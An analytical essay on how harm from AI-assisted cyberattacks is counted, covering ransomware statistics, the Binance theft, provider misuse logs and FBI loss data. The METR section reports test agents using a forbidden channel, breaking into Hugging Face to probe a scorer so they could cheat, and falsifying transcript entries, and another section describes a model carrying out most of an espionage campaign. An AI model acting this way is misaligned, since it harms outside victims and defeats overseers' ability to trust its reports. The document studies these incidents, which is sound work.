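| FunkSec | 74 | yes | Check Point report on the group's alleged use of AI |

The ten counts add up to exactly 2,811, the paper's total for all recorded attacks. The total therefore almost certainly leaves out every other ransomware group, which would make 80.83 percent the share of the ten groups' attacks that eight of them carried out. Siegel and colleagues also described the 2,811 attacks as covering both 2023 and 2024, but that can't be right, because their yearly figures give the eight groups alone 4,534 attacks over those two years.

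Judging by the titles of the cited sources, only the one for FunkSec is about attackers who had already used AI. If FunkSec used AI in all 74 of its attacks and no other group is counted, the share of attacks that used AI would be 2.6 percent. If all eight groups used AI, but only in one attack out of ten, the share would be about 8 percent.

The paper attracted little public criticism for months, and its claim became stronger as others repeated it. In September 2025, Sivesind wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks. Then the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and complained that it labelled almost every major group an AI user without evidence (TechRadar, *Well, that is awkward*, 2025). He pointed out that the CISA reports never mentioned AI, and that Safe Security sold an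 AI product against the threat the paper described. The paper even gave WannaCry and NotPetya, two malicious programs from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

Beaumont also wrote, in a passage quoted in *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, that the companies that respond to break-ins still trace them to stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This is good evidence about how intruders got in, but they could still have used AI in other steps, such as writing malware or negotiating a ransom, so the true share of attacks involving AI could have been above zero.

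MIT Sloan took the paper down in late 2025 and posted a note saying it was being updated. Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that ransomware groups' use of AI was growing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare now. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that MIT had announced a revised version.

### Counting attacks one at a time

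The security writer Daniel Miessler grades the evidence that the attackers used AI for each case in *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public dataset of attacks since January 2023 in which someone has reported or credibly suspected the use of AI. The dataset held 289 cases on 17 November 2026.

| Grade | Cases | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 146 | The AI company, victim, government or main investigator states that the attacker used AI and has evidence such as logs, recovered prompts, a recording or malware that calls a model |
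| Strong | 110 | A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as code that looks machine-written |
| Suspected | 33 | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim |

About half of the 289 cases have the top grade, "confirmed", but only 57 of the 289 were reported by two or more independent publishers. Another 201 were reported by one, and 31 are known only through an incident database. A case can be graded "confirmed" based on an AI company's account of its own logs, even if nobody outside the company has seen them. The "strong" grade depends partly on code style, so it will become less reliable as more programmers use AI.

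The grades also don't measure harm. In 2024, impostors used fake voices of the chief executives of LastPass, Wiz and Ferrari. Miessler graded these cases confirmed, strong and suspected respectively, but all three attempts failed. A count of cases gives each of them the same weight as a theft of billions.

AI assisted a human in 197 of the 289 cases, worked semi-autonomously in 67 and ran the attack on its own in 25. The last two categories together grew from none of the 27 cases in 2024 to 13 of 80 (16 percent) in 2025 and 79 of 177 (45 percent) in 2026. Some of this growth must be real, because the models of 2024 were much worse at carrying out intrusions. Some of it may come from what companies choose to publish, since an attack run by an AI agent is more newsworthy than a criminal using AI to correct the grammar of an email.

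The yearly totals were 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. They depend on reporting as well as on attacks:

published cases = attacks using AI × share in which someone notices the AI × share of those that someone publishes

Suppose attackers used AI in 10,000 attacks in each of 2025 and 2026. If investigators noticed and published 0.8 percent of them in 2025 and 1.77 percent in 2026, the dataset would show 80 cases and then 177, with no increase in attacks. A single announcement can also change the totals. Five of the 27 cases in 2024 involve state-linked groups that used ChatGPT. All five are dated February, when Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed them together.

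The dataset probably makes the growth look steeper than it was, because Miessler built the site over a few weeks in autumn 2026 and had to find the older reports long after their publication (Miessler, 2026, *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*). Other biases make the growth look slower. Companies have not yet written up many of the latest attacks, and investigators may stop mentioning AI once it becomes routine. Miessler also warns that the dataset counts published reports and that some entries are wrong. The dataset is good evidence that many kinds of attackers now use AI, and a useful source of cases to study, but it can't show how fast AI-assisted attacks are growing or how much damage they cause.

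### The Binance theft

On 31 October 2026, two days after the Binance theft, the FBI blamed North Korea and linked the theft to a hacking campaign it calls TraderTraitor (statement quoted in Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The FBI also published a list of cryptocurrency addresses and asked companies to block payments from them. North Korea denied involvement. Identifying the group reveals little about which tools were used, and different people may have handled different stages. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers. If an AI agent did run the laundering, it might have belonged to the launderers.

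Identifying the tools used took longer. In its first account, the *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, Binance suspected that the attack came through one engineer's compromised laptop. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) summarises the fuller report that Binance published on 3 November. The table lists the stages of the attack and what is known about AI in each.

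| Date | What the attackers did | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| June | Infected a wallet developer's computer through a tampered download and learned who worked on the wallets | The developer had been trying to install an AI coding tool |
| September | Posed as recruiters and gave a second engineer a coding test that contained malware | The recruiters' online profiles might have been AI-made, but nobody has shown this |
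| 20 October | Used the second engineer's computer to take control of two wallet developers' systems | They used one of Binance's internal AI tools |
| 29 October | Ran a malicious script with stolen credentials and moved money out for nearly four hours | None known |
| Afterwards | Laundered the money through thousands of wallets | Automated, but probably not by an AI agent |

The June infection produced the most misleading account of AI's role. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) describes a developer who wanted to try "vibe coding", which means having AI write software from plain instructions. The developer clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing other software. The developer was looking for AI tools, but any other popular download would have served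 the attackers just as well.

It is harder to judge whether AI was used in the September interviews. Binance called the deception more advanced than earlier ones because the impostors shared a social media account with personal photos and videos. Landymore wondered whether AI had made the photos and videos. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports a video call with the supposed chief executive, while Landymore describes a follow-up interview by text. A deepfake is possible in a video call but not in a text chat, so a recording of the call would be valuable evidence. Fake job interviews were already a well-known North Korean technique, and a human actor could have played the chief executive.

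In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal says the only new element of the attack was the victim's internal AI tool, rather than any AI the attacker had. Segal's company, Cybore, makes a system for detecting suspicious activity in Zoom calls. The other steps relied on a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad, and Segal says none of them required a model.

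Segal's argument fits the published timeline, and it greatly narrows the role AI could have played. It doesn't settle how much the AI tool mattered on 20 October. If the attackers had another way to reach the wallet developers' systems, the tool may only have saved them time. If they had none, the theft would have failed without it. The expected counterfactual harm is

$6.3 billion × probability that the theft would have failed without the AI tool

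This assumes that a successful theft without the tool would have taken the same amount. By 3 November, Binance and its partners had also frozen about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, leaving $3.45 billion. The last column of the table applies the same probabilities to that smaller sum, assuming Binance recovers everything frozen.

| Reading of the 20 October step | Chance of failure without the tool | AI-caused loss | AI-caused loss after freezing |
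|---|---|---|---|
| The attackers had another way in | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| They had an even chance of finding one | 50% | $3.15bn | about $1.73bn |
| The tool was indispensable | 100% | $6.3bn | $3.45bn |

In all three rows the AI-touched loss is the full $6.3 billion, because the attackers used AI at one stage. The attributable share could be anything from zero to 100 percent, and the known facts do little to narrow that range. The attackers had infected the second engineer's computer in September but took control of the wallet developers' systems only on 20 October, with the tool's help, which is some reason to think the tool mattered. But they had spent months on the operation and had already tricked two employees, so they might well have found another route.

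Even if AI's share were 100 percent, it would not be the only cause, because the theft might also have failed without the fake interview or the overly broad permission.

The answer also depends on whether an analyst imagines removing the attackers' AI or Binance's. Nobody has shown that the attackers used a model of their own, so on present evidence, denying them access to commercial models would have prevented none of the loss, whereas removing or restricting Binance's internal tool might have prevented all of it. A regulator who attributed the $6.3 billion to criminals' access to AI would therefore be addressing the wrong problem.

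Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attackers used a self-destruct mechanism that erased their tools and traces as they went. Records of the internal AI tool may have survived, since the tool belonged to Binance. The most useful records would be the instructions the tool received on 20 October and the permissions it had. The share of the loss caused by AI is probably close to zero if the second engineer's ordinary account could have reached the same systems, but it could be close to 100 percent if only the AI tool could reach them.

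## What AI companies' logs and outside investigations show

Binance may still have records of what its internal AI tool did on 20 October, and AI companies keep similar logs of how people use their models. A victim might notice only that someone has used a stolen password, but the AI company's logs might show the attacker asking for the program that stole it, reporting an error and asking for a fix. Timing can also help identify an attacker. The people behind an espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

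Logs usually don't show whether an attack worked, how much it harmed the victim or what other tools the attacker used. The account may also belong to someone other than the attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Logs show more about an attack when an AI agent carries it out, because the result of each step is sent back to the model. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. But some of the information in the logs is only what the attackers claimed. In a case involving an energy company, criminals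 claimed they could control the current of car chargers in customers' homes, and Anthropic reported this as a claim.

In the same report, Anthropic defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", or counterfactual harm. It judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Investigators can see from logs that criminals emptied a database within hours, but not what they would have stolen without AI. The criminals in the software-provider case were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group already known for large data thefts, so they would probably have stolen something without AI. Anthropic also chose its most notable and novel cases, so they are a poor guide to how common such attacks are.

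### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, summarised what each account had done, picked out the techniques and matched them to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods run by the American nonprofit MITRE. This gave 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account.

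Most of the accounts used Claude, Anthropic's model, to prepare attacks. About 67 percent (560 of 832) used it to develop malware, while only 6.5 percent (54) used it to move through a victim's network after breaking in. Techniques for taking data out of a network and techniques for disrupting or destroying systems each made up 2.8 percent of the observations.

These percentages describe requests to one company's model, and an attacker who never asked Claude for help inside a network may have used ordinary tools there. The sample also leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to match against the catalogue, which probably favours busy users over those who asked only a question or two. One group can also run several accounts, so a count of accounts is not a count of attackers.

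### What the ARiES score measures

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). A traditional formula for cyber risk multiplies three factors:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

ARiES puts the model's contribution in the place of vulnerability, and adds:

ARiES = threat posed by the user + model's contribution + observed or potential impact

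Guru and colleagues add the factors in their risk score because multiplying them would give zero whenever one factor is zero. Someone who has built working malware with Claude but has no known victim would then score zero, even though the company would want to investigate. Adding the factors keeps that account's score high. They acknowledge, as a limitation of this choice, that the score ranks how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

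The table shows how much such a ranking can differ from a ranking by harm. The accounts and their marks out of ten are invented, and the real score may weight its parts differently.

| Account | Threat | AI's contribution | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled group with working malware and no known victim | 9 | 9 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Fraudster who has robbed a few small firms | 8 | 6 | 4 | 18 | 192 |
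| Gang that shut down a hospital with little help from AI | 9 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 90 |

The first two accounts have the same sum, even though only the fraudster has hurt anyone. Multiplying gives them different scores but ranks the fraudster above the gang that closed a hospital, because the gang got little help from AI. Neither method measures realized harm or was designed to. ARiES counts potential impact alongside observed impact, so its scores are even further from a record of damage. They are also capped at 100, so they can't distinguish a very damaging campaign from one ten times worse.

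The study checked the score only for consistency. Leaving out the user's technical skill barely changed the ranking of the 832 accounts (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.96). The study did not test whether accounts with higher scores caused larger losses, which would require data from victims.

One of the study's main findings is also partly circular. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through networks had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and Guru and colleagues call this activity the strongest marker of a high-risk user. But they also say their scoring gives it one of the highest risk weights, so accounts that did it were bound to get higher scores.

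### The rise from 33 to 56 percent

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second. The report presents the increase as consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous, though Guru and colleagues add that better detection may have contributed.

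It is possible to work out how much better detection would have to be to explain the whole rise. In the sample,

riskier accounts ÷ low-risk accounts = true ratio × (chance of catching a riskier account ÷ chance of catching a low-risk one)

The ratio of riskier to low-risk accounts among those Anthropic caught and documented rose from 0.50 (33.5 ÷ 66.5) to 1.28 (56.1 ÷ 43.9), about a 2.5-fold increase. If the true mix of users had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at catching and documenting riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones. If it became 1.5 times better, the true ratio would still have risen about 1.7-fold.

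Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, around the start of the study's second half, and responded by expanding its detection and improving the software that flags cyber misuse. These changes may also have raised users' risk scores. Verizon, which published an analysis of 11 months of the same data, lists the number of detection hits among the signals Anthropic used to rate risk. If ARiES counts those hits, a more sensitive detector would raise a user's score even if their behaviour had not changed.

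Users' behaviour also changed, but less than the scores did. Use of Claude to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9 percent, and its use for phishing fell by 8.6 percent. The most common techniques changed little, and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves. A small shift in behaviour can push many accounts over a threshold if their scores are just below it. Verizon also reports that fewer than 1 percent of the users in its version of the data were rated high or critical. If the two sets of ratings are comparable, nearly all of the rise was from low risk to medium.

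The rise therefore probably reflects some real movement towards later stages of attacks, but the published data aren't enough to measure how much. The rise doesn't show that losses increased by 1.7 times, or at all.

### Mostly familiar techniques

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* compared Anthropic's data with a large collection of real breaches. Verizon, an American telecommunications company, compiles the report each year from the records of nearly a hundred contributors, including insurers, police forces and firms that investigate breaches.

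Verizon examined whether AI was helping attackers use unusual methods or only speeding up common ones, using data from Anthropic on 793 users. For each technique a user had sought help with, the company counted how many known pieces of malware or hacking software already used it. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5 percent of the 9,897 observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly automating and scaling up attacks that defenders already knew how to detect.

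That is good evidence about what these users wanted from Claude, but the method could not have found a completely new technique because it covered only behaviour that fits the ATT&CK catalogue of known techniques. Guru and colleagues note that the catalogue has no entry for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack by itself, which is the behaviour they consider most dangerous. Familiar techniques can also do more damage when attackers use them more often. Verizon's result suggests that, of the four factors of harm, AI affects the number of attempts more than the success rate, but it does not show how large that effect is.

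Verizon also compared what users asked AI for with what happened to victims. Phishing made up 44 percent of the requests about getting into a system, but attackers got in through phishing in only 16 percent of breaches, the same as the year before. Verizon suggested that AI was perhaps not making phishing of organisations more successful. Few analyses compare provider logs with outcomes. Counts would make the comparison stronger, because phishing's share can stay flat while all kinds of breach increase. Verizon also notes that its data doesn't cover fraud against individuals, where AI may have helped more.

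### How 31 percent became a figure about AI

The most repeated number in Verizon's report is the share of breaches in which attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability, which rose from 20 percent to 31 percent in a year. The figure excludes breaches that began with an employee's mistake or misuse of access. It doesn't show whether the attackers used AI to find the vulnerability or write the exploit.

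The confusion began with Verizon's press release of 19 May, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). It said that 31 percent of breaches start with vulnerability exploitation "in an AI world", that attackers were using AI to exploit known flaws faster, and that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" were in the news. Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) combined these remarks and reported that AI-detected vulnerabilities had overtaken stolen credentials in data breaches.

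Other outlets tied the number directly to AI. The headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* credited AI with helping hackers in 31 percent of recent breaches. Three days after the press release, ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cyber response team, repeated the claim in *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). The trade magazine Healthcare Innovation left the number out of its headline, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Exploitation Now Leading Cause of Data Breaches, Verizon Report Finds*, but made the same mistake. Another version of the Reuters story, Shepardson's *AI-related data breaches surging, Verizon report says*, correctly said that software flaws had overtaken stolen credentials, but its headline called the breaches AI-related.

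The true share of breaches involving AI could be lower than 31 percent, because many attackers who exploit a flaw use ready-made tools, or higher, because others use AI to write phishing messages and never exploit a flaw. The report also contains reasons for the increase that don't require AI. Organisations had about 50 percent more critical flaws to repair than the year before, and they fully repaired only 26 percent of them, down from 38 percent. Four in five of the flaws that attackers exploited almost every day had been public since before 2024.

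### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's best-known case is an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but did not name the victims or estimate their losses.

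Some later accounts did not clearly distinguish targets from victims. CyberScoop wrote that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations. MITRE's catalogue entry on the case, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, lists data theft among the operations at about 30 organisations. The entry follows Anthropic's account closely, so it is not independent confirmation.

Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It inferred this from the number and pace of requests, which reached several per second, and from how little text Claude produced compared with the stolen data it read. The small output suggested that Claude was analysing the data itself instead of writing explanations for a person. The pace shows that nobody was typing each request, but ordinary scripts can also send requests that quickly. Anthropic's announcement originally said "thousands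 of requests per second", which the company corrected a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

The estimate also depends on how work is measured. In one of Anthropic's two examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. People therefore did between 1 and 14 percent of the work, measured by time. Their share was larger if important decisions are the measure, since they chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. Neither measure includes building the software that directed Claude. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called that software the hardest part of the system and the part that took the most human labour.

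Even if AI did 90 percent of the work, it did not necessarily cause 90 percent of the harm. Klein told CyberScoop that the campaign would have taken about ten people without AI. A government with ten spare hackers could have run it anyway, so AI would have added almost no harm. If those ten people were busy attacking someone else, AI made an extra campaign possible, and all of its harm was additional. Provider logs can't show which was true, because the answer depends on how the group would have used its staff without AI.

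The case also shows that a model's output is poor evidence that an attack succeeded. Claude's output often contained exaggerated findings and sometimes made-up ones, such as credentials that did not work. Anyone who counted every reported success would have overestimated the damage. Anthropic's count of a handful of successful intrusions is more credible because its investigators checked them.

#### Criticism of the published evidence

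Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticised the withdrawn ransomware paper, complained that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations use these traces to check whether the same attackers have targeted them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others. This helped some defenders, but the public still had to rely on Anthropic's account.

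Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but objected that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which the attackers could have done with standard tools. This matters for measuring harm that would not have happened without AI, because Anthropic reported that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could have used a private one, and suspected that they wanted people to notice. If she is right, the campaign is a poor guide to how such groups normally use AI, and most of their activity may leave nothing in an American company's logs.

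Later disclosures have been easier to check. Anthropic's September 2026 report names the malware that a Russian espionage group used, and Microsoft had independently described one of the group's methods in July.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research investigated the break-in for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The investigators could ask for more data but could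 not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved.

They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 of those joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

The inquiry also provided the best available account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had given them exercises from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents with impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, not to steal an answer key. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. According to METR, OpenAI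 had not switched on any such check, and the agents had already worked out answers that would have earned full marks. Victims' records could not have revealed any of this, and to Hugging Face the intrusion could have looked like theft or espionage.

It is unusually clear that practically none of the harm to Hugging Face would have happened without AI, because no person asked for the attack and the instructions limited the agents to their assigned targets. But the inquiry did not measure that harm, because its agreed scope excluded the extent of the security breach. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation.

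#### How complete the records were

OpenAI found METR's first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of that search, OpenAI searched more broadly for every agent that had used the main message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. This check makes the figure of 1,200 agents much more reliable, and provider studies seldom include one.

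The evidence had other weaknesses that were harder to fix. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the investigators reconstructed the times and tested their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, although every case the investigators found was a small experiment. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the system that stored it, so METR could not rule out that messages had been deleted.

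There was so much text that the investigators also had to rely on AI for much of the analysis. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. It once missed a large amount of data, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR warned that its own descriptions of the agents' reasoning might therefore be too charitable, and that it could not rule out deliberate deception. These problems affect the findings on motive more than the count of agents.

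OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also admitted that it had made some wording and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators, though it stood by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and suggested that this might have to be required by law.

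### What inspectors would need to record

More such incidents are likely to need investigating. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*). It said it was planning an independent review with METR.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks an inquiry should establish, among other things, which models were involved, what safeguards were in force, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. The answers would help explain why an incident happened, but estimating the harm requires further records, many of which AI companies don't have.

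| Record | Likely holder | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Complete transcripts with exact times, saved where agents can't alter them | AI company | What the attacker or agent did, and in what order |
| Total number of accounts or runs, and the rule for choosing which to examine | AI company | Whether the sample is typical |
| Dates of changes to detection software | AI company | Whether a rise in cases is real |
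| Systems entered, data copied or changed, hours of lost service | Victim | Whether the attack worked |
| Costs of repair, lost business, ransoms and later fraud, over a stated period | Victim, insurer, bank | Realized harm |
| The attacker's other tools and earlier results | Police, other AI companies | Counterfactual harm |

Inspectors would have to match the company's records with the victim's, which requires accurate clocks on both sides and a shared identifier, such as a network address. They should also choose the sample themselves, since METR's first set of transcripts was much less complete than its last. A company could run an old version of its detector alongside the new one to help tell whether a rise in flagged high-risk accounts comes from worse behaviour or better detection. If the old version also flagged more of these accounts, better detection alone would be a less likely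 explanation.

The IAEA's counts at Natanz were useful because they began before the damage, whereas METR arrived more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. METR estimates that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts earlier. Losses may take longer to appear because criminals can use stolen data long after the break-in, so inspectors would need to return to the victims after the technical inquiry ends.

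## What complaint and insurance data show about losses

AI companies' logs can show what an attacker did, but victims' losses are recorded elsewhere, in police complaints, insurance claims, disclosures to shareholders and ransom payments that outsiders can trace. These records measure realized harm more directly than logs do. However, most were created for other purposes, such as catching criminals and settling claims, and contain nothing about the attacker's tools.

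### Who is missing from each record

| Record | How it comes about | Who or what is missing | Likely error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police complaints | Victims fill in a form, and analysts sort the crimes and adjust the losses | Victims who never report, and many indirect costs | Too low, though single entries can be too high |
| Insurance claims | An insurer checks the loss before paying | Uninsured victims, small losses and anything the policy excludes | Too low for a whole economy, but fairly accurate for each claim |
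| Company filings | A listed company tells investors about a serious incident | Private firms and smaller incidents | Too low, and often without any amount |
| Blockchain tracing | Analysts add up payments to addresses they have linked to criminals | Payments to unknown addresses, and every cost except the ransom | Too low at first, then rising as analysts link more addresses |
| Surveys | Researchers question a sample and scale up the answers | People who refuse to answer | Unstable, and often too high |

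The gaps in complaint data can be very large. In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), a website for reporting online crime, received 3,611 complaints about ransomware, with losses of $32.3 million. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransoms that year, 25 times as much. Its count covers the whole world, but that probably explains only part of the difference. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) says that the ransomware figure normally leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, that some victims give no amount, and that reports made directly to FBI field offices are excluded. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) points out that an unknown number of victims of all kinds of online crime never report it.

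Some IC3 loss figures may be too high. In a recovery scam, criminals offer, for a fee, to get back money the victim has already lost. The FBI notes that its loss figure for these scams, about $1.4 billion in 2025, may include the victims' original losses.

Insurers have a financial reason to check what a customer lost, so the amounts in their data are more reliable. But their customers are not typical, because insurers often ask about security before selling a policy. An insurer's figures for cyber claims may also leave out thefts covered by a crime policy. Snape (2026) reports in *Wire fraud exposes the gaps between cyber and crime coverage* that the outcome of a claim can depend on who transferred the money, where it went and how the company verified the request.

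Company filings are the least informative source. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material, meaning important to investors. Few companies know the cost by then. The rule requires them to describe the nature and impact of the incident, but does not specifically require them to say whether the attacker used AI.

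### Heavy tails and the trouble with surveys

Losses from cybercrime have a heavy tail, meaning most are small but a few large ones make up much of the total. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, puts the median loss from a breach at nearly $3 million and the average among the costliest tenth at more than $28 million in 2024. Among 100 such breaches, the ten largest would cost over $280 million, while the other 90 would cost $270 million if they averaged $3 million each.

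When a few very large losses make up much of a total, the total can jump from one year to the next even if the typical crime stays the same. The $6.3 billion theft from Binance in October 2026 equals 30 percent of all losses reported to the FBI in 2025. If Binance reported the theft to IC3 and mentioned AI, that one complaint would raise the FBI's figure for AI-related losses to eight times its 2025 level.

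Heavy tails do the most damage to surveys. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, two researchers at Microsoft, explained why in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011). A survey estimates losses like this:

estimated total = (sum of reported losses ÷ people asked) × population

If researchers survey 1,000 people in a country of 200 million adults, each respondent represents 200,000 people. One respondent who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the national estimate. The researchers usually can't check whether the claim is true or whether the respondent typed an extra zero.

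Such errors don't cancel out, because nobody can report a negative loss. A person who forgets a $500 theft lowers the sum by $500, but an exaggeration can raise it by any amount. The paper's title refers to the same problem in surveys of sexual behaviour, where men report far more female partners than women report male ones. The two totals should match, and a few men with very high claims account for most of the gap. Florêncio and Herley found that a handful of people's answers dominated most of the cybercrime surveys they examined.

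Survey estimates are even less reliable for AI-assisted fraud because it has fewer victims. Suppose that in a country of 200 million adults, one in 100 loses money to online fraud each year, AI plays a part in one case in 20, and each victim of AI-assisted fraud loses $40,000. The true national loss from AI-assisted fraud is then $4 billion. A survey of 1,000 adults would include an average of 0.5 victims. About six in ten such surveys would include no victims and give an estimate of zero, while a survey that included one would give an estimate of $8 billion.

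Some insurance surveys collect opinions instead of loss data, so they can show what insurers are worried about but don't measure losses. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, surveyed its members this way in mid-2025 because the market had no claims data on AI.

### The FBI's $893 million

IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with total losses of $20.877 billion. AI was mentioned in 22,364 complaints (2.2 percent), and the people who made them reported losing $893 million (4.3 percent of total losses). Investment fraud accounted for about $632 million of the AI figure, or 71 percent. People aged 60 or over lost about $352 million of the $893 million.

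The FBI labels any complaint that mentions artificial intelligence "AI Related", whether or not the criminal used AI. The label covers a victim who only suspected a chatbot, and would also cover someone who invested in a fake AI company whose operators used no AI.

The table compares complaints that mention AI with the rest. The averages come from dividing the FBI's losses by its complaint counts.

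| Crime type | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of that type's complaints | Loss in those complaints | Average loss, AI mentioned | Average loss, AI not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0m | $145,000 | $117,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3m | $224,000 | $122,000 |
| Fake technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5m | $34,000 | $45,000 |
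| Romance and similar scams | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0m | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Computer intrusion (five types) | 144 | 1.4% | $6.3m | $44,000 | $51,000 |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3m | $40,000 | $20,000 |

In the bottom row, the average loss is about twice as high for complaints that mention AI, mostly because more of them involve investment fraud, which is very costly. Investment fraud makes up 19 percent of the complaints that mention AI but only 7 percent of all complaints. Within individual crime types, the average loss is higher with AI in two and lower in three. Even the two higher averages may not be due to AI, since people who lose a lot have more reason to investigate what happened and to write a detailed complaint, which is more likely to mention AI.

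#### How little of it involves breaking into computers

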